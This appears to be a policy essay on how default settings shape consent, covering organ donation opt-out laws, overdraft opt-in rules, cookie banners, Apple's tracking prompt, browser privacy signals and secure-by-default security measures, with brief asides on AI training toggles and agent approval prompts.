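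Recorded consent can jump while donations stay the same. Suppose hospitals approach the families of 1,000 patients, of whom 400 had registered as donors, 40 had registered a refusal and 560 had done nothing, which is roughly how England's register divides the population. If 90 percent of the registered donors' families agree, that gives 360 donations. If 45 percent of the families of patients who had done nothing agree, that gives 252 more, for a total of 612. Switching from an opt-in law to an opt-out law raises the number of patients counted as consenting from 400 to 960, but the total stays at 612 unless the law makes the families of patients who had done nothing more likely to agree.

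Under an opt-out system, relatives have some reason to give presumed consent less weight than a stated wish. A person who never registered a choice may have been willing, undecided or unaware of the law, and the register does not show which. Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*, cite experiments in which people saw a presumed wish to donate as weaker and more ambiguous than a stated one. They also cite an estimate that changing the default alone would increase organ recovery by 0 to 5 percent where hospitals respect families' wishes.

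If hospitals had overridden the wishes of the 602 bereaved families who refused, and three-quarters of those patients had gone on to donate, the United Kingdom would have gained about 450 donors on top of its 1,429 that year, a rise of nearly a third.

Chan, Gupta and Xu (2026), in *Opt In?*, model organ donation as a game in which a person decides whether to take the trouble to record a wish, and the family later sees the record and decides whether to overturn it. If registering takes only a tick on a driving licence form, an opt-in yes gives the family clear evidence of the person's wish. If registering is a lot of trouble, many willing people never do it, and an opt-out law can produce more donations as long as families cannot easily overturn it. In their laboratory experiment, opt-in generally did at least as well as opt-out unless registering was a lot of trouble and the family had little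 power. Similarly, in their data from 94 countries, opt-out laws were associated with more donations only where the authorities enforced them strictly and limited the family's veto. Such strict laws are now rare.

### Comparisons between countries and over time

Arshad, Anderson and Sharif (2019), in *Comparison of organ donation and transplantation rates between opt-out and opt-in systems*, compared 35 wealthy countries using 2016 data. The 17 with opt-out laws had 20.3 deceased donors per million people and the 18 with opt-in laws had 15.4, but the difference was not statistically significant. A gap of almost a third would matter if it were real, but 35 very different countries are too few to tell whether it is. Opt-out countries had 4.8 living donors (people who give a kidney or part of their liver) per million, against 15.7 in opt-in countries. Total transplant rates were nearly equal.

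Felder and Abbasi (2025), in *Does opt-out legislation crowd out living organ donations?*, compared 26 countries from 2002 to 2022. Opt-out countries had more transplants from deceased donors and fewer from living donors than opt-in countries, and their total of 62.4 per million people was almost identical. After adjusting for health spending and religion, Felder and Abbasi estimated that opt-out laws were associated with about ten more deceased-donor transplants per million. But 10 of the 16 opt-out countries were mostly Catholic, compared with 2 of the 10 opt-in countries, so the effects of law and religion are hard to separate. An earlier review by Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum, *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), also favoured presumed consent, as one factor among many.

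Comparing the same country before and after it changes its law avoids some of this difficulty. Dallacker and colleagues found 39 countries with presumed consent but could study only Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales. Most of the others had too little data from before the change, and a few already commonly practised presumed consent before making it law. The odds of donation rose by about 2.7 percent a year regardless of the law. The switch to presumed consent was associated with a 1.7 percent fall in the odds, with a plausible range from a 6.6 percent fall to a 3.5 percent rise.

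Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, compared six countries that switched to opt-out with 18 that kept opt-in. They subtracted the change in the opt-in countries from the change in each switching country over the same years. Switching was associated with an average increase of 1.2 deceased donors per million people, or 7 percent, which was not statistically significant. Argentina and Wales each gained about five per million, and England lost about three.

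Schulze Spuentrup (2023) compared Argentina and Wales with weighted combinations of similar countries and found a considerable benefit. These two had the clearest gains of the six countries in the later study, so they are a poor guide to what a typical country should expect. Their gains may still be real. Dallacker and colleagues tested whether donations rose faster than a country's own trend, while the other two studies compared the rise with donations elsewhere. A country where donations were already rising while they stayed flat elsewhere could show a gain on the second test but not on the first.

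Güntürkün and colleagues also estimated that switching to an opt-out system reduced living donors by 4.6 per million, or 29 percent, though the plausible range ran from less than one to nearly nine per million. They suggest that people assume an opt-out law has solved the shortage. In one of their surveys, they told Germans that 36 percent of their country had registered as donors and Austrians that 99.5 percent of theirs had. The Austrians were less willing to give an organ to a friend or a stranger while alive, though just as willing to give one to a family member. Other differences between the two countries could explain part of this, but the high registration figure may also have discouraged some living donors.

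### Wales, England, the Netherlands and Spain

Wales introduced a soft opt-out law in December 2015 after a two-year publicity campaign. Over the next 18 months, the consent rate was 61 percent, up from 46 percent in 2014/15. According to *Process evaluation of specialist nurse implementation of a soft opt-out organ donation*, the rate was equally high in the 46 cases of presumed consent, so families did not at first seem more likely to refuse when the person had registered no decision. Consent also rose significantly in the rest of the United Kingdom, which still had opt-in laws, but a later study with 33 months of data concluded that the Welsh law had raised consent. However, *Trends in organ donation in England, Scotland and Wales* (O’Neill, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) found that the Welsh rate fell from 64 percent to 56 percent in the four years to spring 2023.

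England followed with its own opt-out law in May 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19. *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* (Jansen, Wind and colleagues, 2026) reports that family consent fell from 69 percent in 2020 to 57 percent in 2025. England had 1,432 deceased donors in 2019 and 1,207 in 2025. The official evaluation concluded that the law probably did not cause the fall in consent. *What Does the Evaluation of the Organ Donation (Deemed Consent) Act 2019* (McLaughlin and Mays, 2024) explains that the new rule was added to the existing consent forms and procedures, and that the public neither understood it nor saw it as equal to a registered yes. Falling trust may also have played a part, since public ratings of the health service dropped sharply over the same period, but the two declines could have coincided without one causing the other.

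From July 2020, the Netherlands asked every adult to register a choice about organ donation and recorded "No objection" for those who did not reply. By January 2026, 34 percent were registered as yes, 24 percent as no objection and 31 percent as no, while 11 percent had left the decision to relatives or another person. Many people who had never registered before had therefore used the new system to refuse. Families of people recorded as having no objection refused donation in more than half of cases.

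The Dutch family consent rate rose from 42 percent in 2019 to 56 percent in 2025, but much of that rise comes from a change in who was asked. Once a refusal was on record, hospitals often did not approach the family, so many likely refusals dropped out of the calculation. As a share of all potential donors, consent rose only from 33.8 to 35.8 percent, which was not statistically significant. (Jansen and colleagues' table swaps the labels on these two figures, as their yearly totals show.) Donor numbers reached a record 360 in 2024, but Jansen and colleagues attribute this partly to donation after euthanasia and better ways of preserving organs.

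Spain has the highest donation rate in the world, with 46.7 deceased donors per million people in 2022, and a legal framework similar to England's. It passed its opt-out law in 1979, but donations began to rise only about ten years later. Dallacker and colleagues link the rise to a national network of transplant coordinators and to education programmes. Matesanz and Domínguez-Gil (2019), in *Opt-out legislations*, argued more broadly that no country offers a clear example of a lasting increase in donations after a change in the law.

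### Which number to count

An opt-out law directly changes who is registered as a donor, but a transplant still requires a relative's agreement and a hospital that is ready. Some other defaults have no such later step. If a ChatGPT user leaves training switched on, nobody reconsiders the choice before OpenAI uses the conversation, so the share of accounts with the setting on is a fair guide to how many users' chats it may use. A preset that makes an agent ask before it sends an email is more like the organ register, because approval fatigue can lead users to approve emails without checking them. To find out whether the preset works, a company would have to count the harmful emails that were sent.

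## Privacy consent when the company prefers a different answer

A company required to offer a protective privacy setting by default often earns more when people switch away from it. By contrast, an employer that enrols its staff in a retirement plan generally wants them to stay in it, and a health service wants people to remain organ donors. In *When Nudges Fail*, Willis (2013) calls a default slippery if it keeps fewer people in place than lawmakers intended, and argues that this is likely whenever a company opposes the default and controls how it presents the choice to customers.

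When a company wants people to change a privacy default, the usual causes of the default effect stop working or reverse. If changing a setting takes effort, the company can make the change a single click and make keeping the default more tiring. If people read a preset as advice, the company can advise them more forcefully to change it. Willis adds that a default is easiest to undermine when the options are confusing and people are unsure what they want, which is also when defaults are supposed to be strongest.

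### The overdraft rule

Willis's main example is a rule about American bank accounts. When a customer spends more than an account holds, the bank can cover the difference and charge an overdraft fee. In 2006 the typical overdraft on a debit card was about $20 and the typical fee was $27. If the overdraft is treated as a one-week loan, the fee equals an interest rate of more than 7,000 percent a year. Since the summer of 2010, banks have been allowed to charge this fee on cash withdrawals and one-off card purchases only if the customer has opted in. Otherwise they normally decline the payment at no cost to the customer.

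Regulators chose an opt-in default because of research on automatic enrolment in retirement plans, and they expected banks to resist. Customers had to actively opt in after reading a standard notice, and banks had to give the same account terms to customers who did not opt in.

Banks still had many ways to persuade customers to opt in under these rules. They sent out stamped cards with a box to tick, put an opt-in button on cash machines and stationed employees beside the machines to recommend opting in. Some stopped customers from reaching their online accounts until they had clicked yes or no. New customers had to tick a box whether they opted in or stayed out, so keeping the default took as much effort as leaving it. Banks also focused on people who overdrew often, since those customers paid most of the fees.

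In one survey that Willis cites, 60 percent of people who had opted in said that one reason was to avoid a fee for declined card payments, though there was no such fee. In another survey, almost half of those who had opted in did so at least partly to stop the marketing. These findings count against some lawyers' hope that a company's opposition to a default would be useful because the company would have to explain the default to talk people out of it.

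The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator, collected data from a group of large banks for its *Study of Overdraft Programs* (2013). The customers with the most to lose were the most likely to give up the protection.

| Overdrafts and returned payments, January to June 2010 | Share of accounts | Opted in by the end of 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 11.3% |
| 1 to 3 | 10.3% | 27.1% |
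| 4 to 10 | 5.6% | 34.6% |
| More than 10 | 3.1% | 44.7% |

The CFPB's figures support a milder verdict than Willis's conclusion that the rule failed the people it was written for. More than half of the heaviest overdrafters did not opt in, and their overdrafts and returned payments fell from an average of 21.5 in the first half of 2010 to 8.4 in the second. Among equally heavy overdrafters who opted in, the average fell by only 2.9. Some of that difference probably comes from who stayed out, such as people already trying to spend less, but it is large enough that the default very likely saved many people money.

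The differences between banks are better evidence for Willis's argument. At the two banks with the highest opt-in rates, 66 percent of the heaviest overdrafters opted in, compared with 16 percent at the two with the lowest. The same rule applied to all the banks. Their customers may have differed, but hardly enough to explain a 50-point gap, so the rest presumably came from how hard each bank pushed customers to opt in.

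Many customers also didn't know what they had agreed to. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Overdraft Does Not Meet the Needs of Most Consumers* (2017) reports that nearly 70 percent of people who had paid a debit card overdraft fee in the past year did not know they could have such payments declined for free. In the summer of 2022, the CFPB spoke to 36 people on low and moderate incomes for its *Consumer experiences with overdraft programs*. Most of those interviewed individually did not recall opting in, and some thought they would have to close the account to get out. The group is too small to represent the country, but its members were still describing overdraft coverage as something that came with the account twelve years after the opt-in rule began.

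In *Why Not Privacy by Default?* (2014), Willis applies the argument to online tracking. If tracking is on by default, she expects too many people to leave it on, because companies will make it hard to turn off. If it is off by default, she expects too many to turn it on, because companies will keep asking until they do.

### What changes on a cookie banner

Cookie banners have tested that prediction on a large scale. A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser. Some cookies keep items in a shopping basket as the visitor moves between pages, while others let advertising companies recognise the same person on many sites. EU law requires a website to get consent before it stores cookies that it doesn't strictly need. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, defines consent as a free, informed and active choice. The legal default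 is therefore no tracking, but the website designs the banner and usually earns more when visitors agree.

*(Un)informed Consent* (Utz and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that varied the cookie notice on a German shopping website. In one comparison, the notice listed purposes such as analytics and marketing, each with a box beside it. Some visitors saw every box already ticked, and others saw only the box for necessary cookies ticked. Among visitors who either accepted everything or refused everything, 84 percent accepted when every box was ticked and 0.2 percent accepted when only the necessary one was. About three million answers from 2,000 other websites, supplied by the cookie banner company Cookiebot, showed the same pattern.

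This gap is three times the average default effect in the experiments on yes-or-no choices. Differences in visitors' views on tracking can't explain it, since the two groups were alike. Most people who answered a short survey after clicking on a notice said they had clicked because it annoyed them. They wanted to close the notice, and the default ticks determined what the website recorded. Anthropic's training pop-up used much the same design.

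In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens and colleagues, 2020), 40 people in the United States installed a browser extension that showed them consent pop-ups during their ordinary browsing. Removing "Reject all" from the first page, so that refusing took an extra step, raised the acceptance rate by 22 to 23 percentage points. The participants were mostly young, educated and from a computer science mailing list, so they should have been harder to steer than most people. When they later saw a chart of their own answers, 11 of the 40 disagreed, at least somewhat, that the answers matched what they wanted. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on privacy laws, puts the effect of removing the first-page refusal at 20 to 30 points, so the small sample doesn't seem to have distorted the 2020 result.

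A third source, *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024), uses the log of illow.io, another supplier of banners. It covers about 25 million answers on more than 6,000 websites from July 2022 to August 2023. Visitors in GDPR countries at first saw no reject button, and about 10 percent refused. The company added "Reject all" in August 2022, and refusals later peaked above 70 percent. But in December 2022 it also began to treat closing the banner with the X in the corner as refusing everything, when before it had counted as accepting everything. Some of the rise therefore comes from that change.

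| What changed on the screen | Who saw it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes ticked in advance | Visitors to one German site (Utz and colleagues) | Acceptance 84% instead of 0.2% |
| Boxes ticked in advance | Cookiebot's customers' sites, not randomised | Acceptance 99% instead of 6% |
| "Accept" highlighted, no decline button | Phone users on the German site | Acceptance 51% instead of 39% |
| "Reject all" moved off the first page | 40 volunteers (Nouwens and colleagues) | Acceptance up 22 to 23 points |
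| Purposes or companies listed on the first page | The same 40 volunteers | Acceptance down 9 to 20 points |
| "Reject all" added, then the X made a refusal | illow.io's customers' sites | Refusals from about 10% to a peak above 70% |

### What the ruling and the fines achieved

In October 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Planet49, a German company that had run an online lottery with a pre-ticked cookie box. The court held that leaving a pre-ticked box ticked is not consent. A few weeks earlier, Nouwens and colleagues had scanned popular British websites. Of the 680 sites with banners from the five largest suppliers, 56 percent pre-ticked optional boxes. Only 11.8 percent met three basic conditions: no pre-ticked boxes, explicit consent, and refusal as easy as acceptance.

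Germany's highest civil court applied the ruling in May 2020. The share of German websites using a specialist consent supplier rose from about 10 percent in the middle of that year to 35 percent at the end, which suggests that many site owners had been waiting to see whether they would have to comply.

*A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) used web archives to reconstruct the banners on 11,364 European websites. Among sites that had a banner throughout, the share that passed the study's test, which required a reject button, rose from 2.9 percent in 2018 to 30.7 percent in 2024. The method missed around half of all banners, so the trend is more reliable than the percentages themselves. Compliance was higher in countries whose regulators had given clearer guidance and taken more action. One of the researchers works for the French regulator, which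 the study shows in a good light, but the French case is persuasive by itself. In December 2021 the regulator fined Google 150 million euros, and also fined Meta, because refusing cookies took more steps than accepting them. Google then changed its banner across the whole EU.

The companies that supply consent banners did little to improve them. Cookiebot's banners had a reject button on 55 percent of pages, and those of its rival Cookies Consent had one on 13 percent. Dimova and colleagues found that most improvements came from website owners.

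Website owners have found other ways to get consent. *Senseful Consense* (2026) cites a survey of the 500 most popular German websites, in which 86 percent of those that offered a reject button used colour or layout to steer people towards the accept button. Singh, Jin and Kim (2026), in *When the Abyss Looks Back*, measured newer tactics on 14,000 sites. Some sites charge for refusing, and one German magazine asked for four euros. Others make it easy to agree and hard to withdraw later, although the GDPR requires both to be equally easy. Sites that obstructed withdrawal set 25 percent more cookies on average.

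A refusal may also have no effect. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026) cites a study that automatically clicked the cookie banner buttons on 97,000 EU websites and then checked the browser. Of the sites with a reject option, 65 percent still placed analytics or advertising cookies after the refusal. The banner only passes the request to the company that wanted the data. A researcher who only counted reject buttons would have recorded those sites as an improvement.

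### Apple's prompt

Since April 2021, iPhone app makers have had to ask permission through a prompt that Apple controls before tracking someone across other companies' apps and websites. Apple sets the question and the two buttons. The app's maker can add a sentence giving its reason, but it cannot preselect an answer, hide the option to refuse or show the prompt again after a refusal. Apple also withholds the phone's advertising identifier when someone refuses, so the app cannot use it for tracking even if its maker ignores the answer.

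Advertising firms' estimates of how many people allow tracking vary with the method, from about one person in ten worldwide in the first weeks to nearly half in later counts that covered only people who had seen the prompt. Even the highest estimate is far below the 99 percent Cookiebot recorded with pre-ticked boxes. The two questions differ, and an iPhone owner may think differently about an app than about a news site, but much of the gap probably comes from who designed the screen.

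Advertisers lost a good deal. In February 2022, Meta told investors it expected the change to cut its revenue that year by about $10 billion. Meta had reasons to make the harm look large, but companies are also reluctant to give shareholders bad news.

Apple also has an interest in the answer, because it sells advertising in its App Store. In March 2025 France's competition authority fined it 150 million euros. The authority accepted the aim of protecting privacy, but objected that people had to agree twice to allow tracking by other companies' apps but only refuse once to block it, and that Apple treated its own apps more leniently. So even when the company that wants the data doesn't write the question, whoever does can have a conflict of interest. Apple's version still seems closer to a fair question than a banner with the boxes already ticked, and the regulator had only one company to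 examine, rather than the thousands that use cookie banners.

### A signal that answers for the user

A browser could also answer every website automatically, so that nobody has to read a banner. The first attempt was Do Not Track, a signal that a browser sent with each page request. Websites could ignore it. Mozilla left the signal off in its Firefox browser unless the user turned it on. It explained in *Why we won’t enable DNT by default* (2011) that if every copy of Firefox sent the signal, it would reflect Mozilla's opinion rather than the user's.

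Microsoft, by contrast, announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the Do Not Track signal by default. *Remarks on the Relevance of Privacy Expectations for Default Opt-out Settings* (Zimmeck, 2026) describes the response. An advertising industry body told its members that they didn't have to honour a signal set by a browser's maker. One of the editors of the Do Not Track standard wrote a change to Apache, widely used software for running websites, that made it ignore the signal from Internet Explorer 10. Other developers reversed the change within weeks, but the signal never recovered. A California law of 2013 required websites only to disclose how they responded to it, so most disclosed that they ignored it.

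This is an unusual slippery default, because advertising companies didn't need to persuade any users to leave the protective setting. They could refuse to recognise it, with the excuse that it was a default.

Most American states with recent privacy laws now require companies to obey a similar signal. The best-known is Global Privacy Control, which tells a website not to sell or share the visitor's information. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) notes that such signals are still not widely used. A California law, AB 566, requires every browser to include a setting that sends such a signal by 2027.

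The current dispute is whether a browser may have its privacy signal on by default. Colorado's rules don't allow this for a preinstalled browser, because the signal has to represent the person's "affirmative, freely given, and unambiguous choice". A privacy browser that somebody downloads may send the signal from the start, since downloading it counts as the choice. Zimmeck, a computer scientist at Wesleyan University, objects that the same browser then has to behave differently depending on how it reached the device. He proposes using an ordinary customer's expectations as the test instead. Apple advertises Safari as protecting privacy, so on his view people who use it have already chosen, and leaving the signal off might even count as deceptive advertising. A browser from a company that makes its money from data and doesn't promise privacy would have to leave the signal off. California's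 rules are closer to his view, because they accept using a product designed for privacy as a way of making the choice.

A weakness of Zimmeck's test is that people who bought the cheaper phone, or got it from an employer, would start with less protection because of somebody else's advertising. Colorado's rule has a different weakness, which is that it requires proof of a deliberate choice before a company must stop selling most kinds of data, but not before the company starts. It is hard to see why silence would be good evidence that a person agrees to tracking if it isn't good evidence that they object.

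### Defaults that follow the border

Article 25(2) of the EU's GDPR requires a company to process, by default, only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. This covers how much the company collects, what it does with the data, how long it keeps them and who can see them. The rule's weakness is that the company states the purposes itself. A chatbot's maker doesn't need to keep a chat for training in order to answer a question about a rash. But if the company lists improving its models as a separate purpose, it can argue that it needs the chat for that.

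The same product can therefore have different defaults in different places. Workspace, Google's package of email and office software for organisations, has "smart features" that read a user's messages and files to suggest replies, rank search results or help write documents. According to Google's help page for administrators in February 2025, these were off by default for organisations based in Europe or Japan and on by default everywhere else, though this may have changed since. An administrator can choose another default, and each employee can override it.

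A firm in Munich and a firm in Chicago would therefore have had the same software and menus but opposite default settings. German office workers probably don't want suggested replies any less than American ones do, so law explains the difference better than taste does. Google also sold the same package in both places, which is evidence against the claim that such features must be on by default for the product to work.

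Cookie banners also vary by location. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) found that more than 40 percent of banners fully complied with EU rules in the best case, compared with 13.5 percent when both the visitor and the website were outside the EU.

### How often a person has to say no

A privacy default is most likely to stay in place when the company that wants the data doesn't design the consent question, when refusing is as easy as accepting, and when people who refuse aren't asked again. Regulators have worked mainly on making refusal as easy as acceptance, because this is the easiest condition to see in a screenshot, but not asking again may matter as much.

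In the overdraft case, consent lasted until the customer revoked it, but a customer who refused could be asked again at the next phone call or login. Suppose a company asks 100 people for their data once a month, and each has a 10 percent chance of agreeing each time, perhaps because they are in a hurry. After one request, 10 have agreed. After a year, 72 have, although people are no more willing than they were at the start. Assuming that everyone is equally likely to agree is too simple. If half of the people would never agree and the other half had a 20 percent chance each time, 10 would still agree at the first request, but only 47 would have agreed by the end of the year.

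A company that keeps asking people until they accept could truthfully report that every one of them clicked "Accept" on a clear screen with two equal buttons. A rule about the screen's design would not catch this. Preventing it would require a refusal to last as long as a consent does, which is roughly how Apple's prompt already works.

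## Security protections switched on for every customer

Security defaults ought to be easier to keep in place than privacy defaults, because a company that wants its customers' data gains when they abandon a privacy default, while a software maker gains nothing when a thief steals a customer's password. For years, though, many makers left basic protections off because some customers found them annoying, or sold the better ones only in expensive plans. Since 2019, several makers and governments have pushed for products that are secure by default, meaning the protections are on from first use, and some have measured the results.

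### Login checks for organisations without specialists

Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity besides the password, usually a code or a tap on a phone. In *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World*, Weinert (2022), then Microsoft's director of identity security, explained why the company stopped leaving customers to turn this on themselves. Weinert wrote that many companies had no security experts and often no IT staff, and that these organisations tended to have the most compromised accounts.

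In October 2019 Microsoft began giving new customer organisations a set of rules called security defaults. All staff have to register for multi-factor login. Administrators use it every time they sign in, and other staff use it when Microsoft judges it necessary, based on factors such as location and device. Administrators can switch off the whole set, so the rules are a default for them, but other staff have to follow whatever is in place.

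By May 2022, Microsoft's security defaults covered more than 30 million organisations, which had 80 percent less compromise than Microsoft's customer organisations as a whole. This compares different organisations, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the defaults. Most of the protected organisations had probably joined since late 2019, and many may have been small or barely used, which would give attackers less to attack. But the comparison group also included the protected organisations, so the gap is smaller than it would be against unprotected customers alone.

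Weinert also wrote that more than 99.9 percent of hacked accounts had no multi-factor login. How much protection this implies depends on how many accounts used multi-factor login. If 10 percent did, those accounts were about 99 percent less likely to be hacked than the rest. If only 1 percent did, they were about 90 percent less likely. The people who turned it on were probably more careful in other ways too, so multi-factor login probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

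On an undated page, Microsoft reports that it enabled security defaults for 20 million customers on free plans and that 94 percent keep them. Some of those organisations may keep them only because nobody looks at the settings. That matters less than it does with an agent's approval prompts, because login requires a second proof of identity even when nobody is paying attention.

In the summer of 2022 Microsoft extended the defaults to older customers, whose administrators could accept, wait up to 14 days or refuse. It began with organisations that didn't rely on old mail programs, which the defaults block because they cannot ask for a second proof of identity. In its guide to security defaults, Microsoft gives Office 2010 as an example and says that most compromising sign-in attempts come through such old connections. The first wave therefore left out some of the most exposed customers, whose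 email the defaults would have cut off.

The free rules are also all or nothing. If a dental practice with 12 staff has an old scanner that emails documents through an outdated connection, it can either replace the scanner or switch off the defaults for everybody. Finer rules require a paid licence, much as finer controls over ChatGPT come only with larger plans.

Microsoft has since given customers less choice. Gupta (2024) announced that staff could no longer wait up to 14 days to register for multi-factor login, a period when a stolen password might still have been enough to get in. That October, according to Microsoft, it also began requiring multi-factor login for people signing in to Azure, its cloud computing service. Administrators could postpone this requirement but not refuse it.

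Google set a similar default for people at home. During 2021 it turned on two-step verification for more than 150 million users of personal accounts, who could turn it off, and it later reported that compromises among them had fallen by half. Google chose accounts that already had a backup way to sign in, to avoid locking people out, so the result may not hold for every account. It is still good evidence that a protective default can work for individuals who have no administrator.

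### Blocking macros from the internet

A macro is a small program stored inside a document. An accountant might use one to tidy a monthly spreadsheet, but criminals also hid macros in fake invoices to install harmful software. Office already kept macros off until the user agreed, but that took one click on a button marked "Enable content", and criminals used the fake invoices to urge people to click it.

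According to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*, Windows marks files that come from the internet, and when someone opens a marked file, Office shows a warning with no button to enable macros. A user who still wants the macro has to open the file's properties and tick a box labelled "Unblock". The new default mainly made approval slower and moved it out of the document.

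Microsoft announced in February 2022 that Office would block macros in files from the internet by default, and it began testing the block in April. In early July it started to withdraw the block "based on feedback received", according to an employee's comment quoted by The Hacker News (2022). After criticism from security experts, Microsoft brought the block back on 27 July.

The block also stopped some legitimate files. Office could treat a company's own network folder as part of the internet, and templates and add-ins from outside stopped working until somebody approved them. An organisation can mark a location as trusted, but everything there then gets extra permissions, including any files an attacker puts there. Only the enterprise edition of Microsoft 365, not the business edition, lets administrators set central rules for macros. The Mac and phone versions of Office did not get the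 block.

The Record's *Hacker use of Microsoft macros plummeted after default block* (2022) reports that attackers' use of macros fell by two-thirds between October 2021 and June 2022, according to the security company Proofpoint. But most customers didn't get Microsoft's default block until late July, so blocked macros on their computers can't explain that fall. Attackers probably changed their methods when Microsoft announced its plans, which included a separate block on an older kind of Excel macro.

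IBM's security researchers found that spam carrying documents with malicious macros fell by 93 percent the following year, when the block was in general use. Criminals had meanwhile moved to other kinds of file. Proofpoint counted a 175 percent rise in campaigns using compressed archives, disk images and Windows shortcuts. Early in 2023 several groups hid their programs in files for OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking software, until Microsoft restricted those as well. Many then turned to links and PDFs, which companies cannot block entirely because ordinary emails often contain them.

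Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* calls the macro block the main reason for this experimentation. These figures don't count infected computers, so the fall in macros overstates the fall in harm. The block probably still helped, because criminals had to replace a reliable method with longer chains of steps, any of which can fail.

### Updates that install themselves

In 2023, criminals who sent spam documents most often exploited a flaw in an old equation editor in Office. Microsoft had released a fix in November 2017. A computer with its updates installed was safe from that attack, even if its owner had never heard of the flaw.

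In 2009 Thomas Duebendorfer of Google and Stefan Frei of ETH Zurich used Google's server logs to compare how quickly people updated their web browsers. Three weeks after a new release, 97 percent of Chrome's users had it, because Chrome updated itself without asking. Opera required users to reinstall the whole program, and only 24 percent had the new version. The researchers did not measure how many attacks the updates prevented.

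Home users have sometimes had stricter update settings than organisations. When Windows 10 came out in 2015, its home edition had no ordinary option to refuse updates, while organisations with business editions could delay them to test for problems. Users mostly complained that their computers restarted at bad moments, but automatic updates can cause much more serious problems. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. Some customers had chosen to stay a version behind, but that setting didn't cover this type of update. CrowdStrike later began releasing such updates in stages and gave customers more control over them.

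### Paying extra to see a break-in

In June 2023 the US State Department detected an intrusion into its email. Hackers linked to China had used a stolen Microsoft key to forge proof that they had signed in, which bypassed multi-factor login. The department found them because it paid for a plan whose logs recorded when someone opened a message. Victims on cheaper plans had no such record. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, later found that the intrusion had affected 22 organisations and more than 500 people, and that Microsoft could have prevented it.

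Microsoft had a commercial reason to charge extra for detailed logs, since they take storage and many small customers would never read them. That reason looks weak when customers are paying extra to detect Microsoft's own mistakes. Even a firm that never reads its logs can give them to an investigator. In July 2023, about a week after disclosing the intrusion, Microsoft promised to include more detailed logs in its standard plans at no extra cost from that September. It also extended the time it kept standard logs from 90 to 180 days.

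Customers have made the same complaint about single sign-on, which lets employees reach many programs through one company login. When somebody leaves, the employer can close that login instead of a dozen separate accounts. Many software companies include it only in their most expensive plans, and the website The SSO Wall of Shame lists the mark-ups. Sellers can answer that large customers want the feature most and cost more to support, but a firm of 20 that needs only single sign-on may have to buy a whole package designed for large companies.

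The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) says in its *Secure by Design Pledge* that software makers should provide multi-factor login, logging and single sign-on at no extra cost. It suggests that online services keep logs for a set period, such as six months, at no charge.

### From a voluntary pledge to a legal duty

The pledge was part of Secure by Design, a programme that CISA began in April 2023 to move responsibility for security from users to manufacturers. Axios' *CISA lays out how to practice secure-by-design* (2023) noted that many saw the voluntary principles as a first step towards making software companies liable for flaws in their products, a goal of the Biden administration. The pledge followed in May 2024, and hundreds of companies have signed it. Companies that sign commit to a year of good-faith effort on goals such as automatic updates and fewer shared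 passwords, but CISA does not check whether they follow through.

The two officials who led the programme, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, resigned in April 2025 (Cybersecurity Dive, 2025). The programme still had a manager that June, when Washington Technology's *Secure by Design is just the start, CISA official says* (2025) quoted him comparing its principles to locking a house's front door. CISA has since archived its page on the programme's first year, but it hasn't dropped the idea. *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026) describes a review that the agency published in August 2026. The review looked at CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and found that 41.5 percent belonged to types that had ranked among the most dangerous nearly every year since 2019. CISA blamed software makers' culture and their slow adoption of Secure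 by Design.

CISA lacks the resources to match its ambitions. Geller (2026), in *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*, reports that the agency was still recovering from major workforce cuts when it published its four-year plan in October. Two weeks later, Zabierek and Lord (2026), in *Introducing the Software Safety Institute*, launched a nonprofit to continue the argument from outside government. They object to asking customers to install fixes ever faster, because customers did not create the flaws and software makers are best placed to prevent them.

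Britain and the European Union have gone further and made some secure presets a legal duty.

| | CISA's pledge | UK password rule | EU Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | May 2024 | 29 April 2024 | Reporting duties from 11 September 2026, most others from 11 December 2027 |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Fines of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue | Fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover |
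| Products | Software for organisations | Consumer devices that connect to the internet or a network | Most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network |
| Preset | Multi-factor login and automatic updates among the suggested methods | A password unique to each device, or one that the user sets | A secure configuration, with automatic security updates where applicable |
| Main exceptions | Consumer products, unless the maker volunteers them | Most laptops and desktops, medical devices, smart meters, electric car chargers | Cars, aircraft and medical devices under other EU rules, non-commercial open-source software |

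The UK rule targets a preset that was dangerous for everyone. If a manufacturer gives every camera the same password, anyone who looks it up can try it on all of them. In 2016 criminals used software called Mirai and a list of about 60 such logins to take over hundreds of thousands of cameras and home routers, then used the devices to flood other computers with traffic. That October, one such attack made Twitter, Netflix and other sites hard to reach. Most of the cameras' owners probably noticed nothing, so neither they nor the manufacturers had much reason to act. The rule still lets owners choose a bad password later. It also doesn't cover cameras sold before 2024, so any benefit will arrive slowly as people replace them.

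The EU act covers more settings and leaves more to judgement. Manufacturers must assess the risks of a product and supply it in a secure configuration, which the customer can change. They may agree to a different configuration only with a business customer and for a custom-made product, so they can't use consumer terms to avoid the duty. Automatic security updates must be on by default where they suit the product, and customers must be able to postpone them or opt out easily. The act's introductory text makes an exception for professional networks and factories, where an unexpected update could interrupt work.

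This duty depends heavily on the meaning of "secure", which each manufacturer first interprets through its own risk assessment. Privacy law has a similar weakness, because companies state what they need data for. Authorities can challenge a poor assessment, but proving that a complicated program has an insecure configuration is harder than proving that two cameras have the same password.

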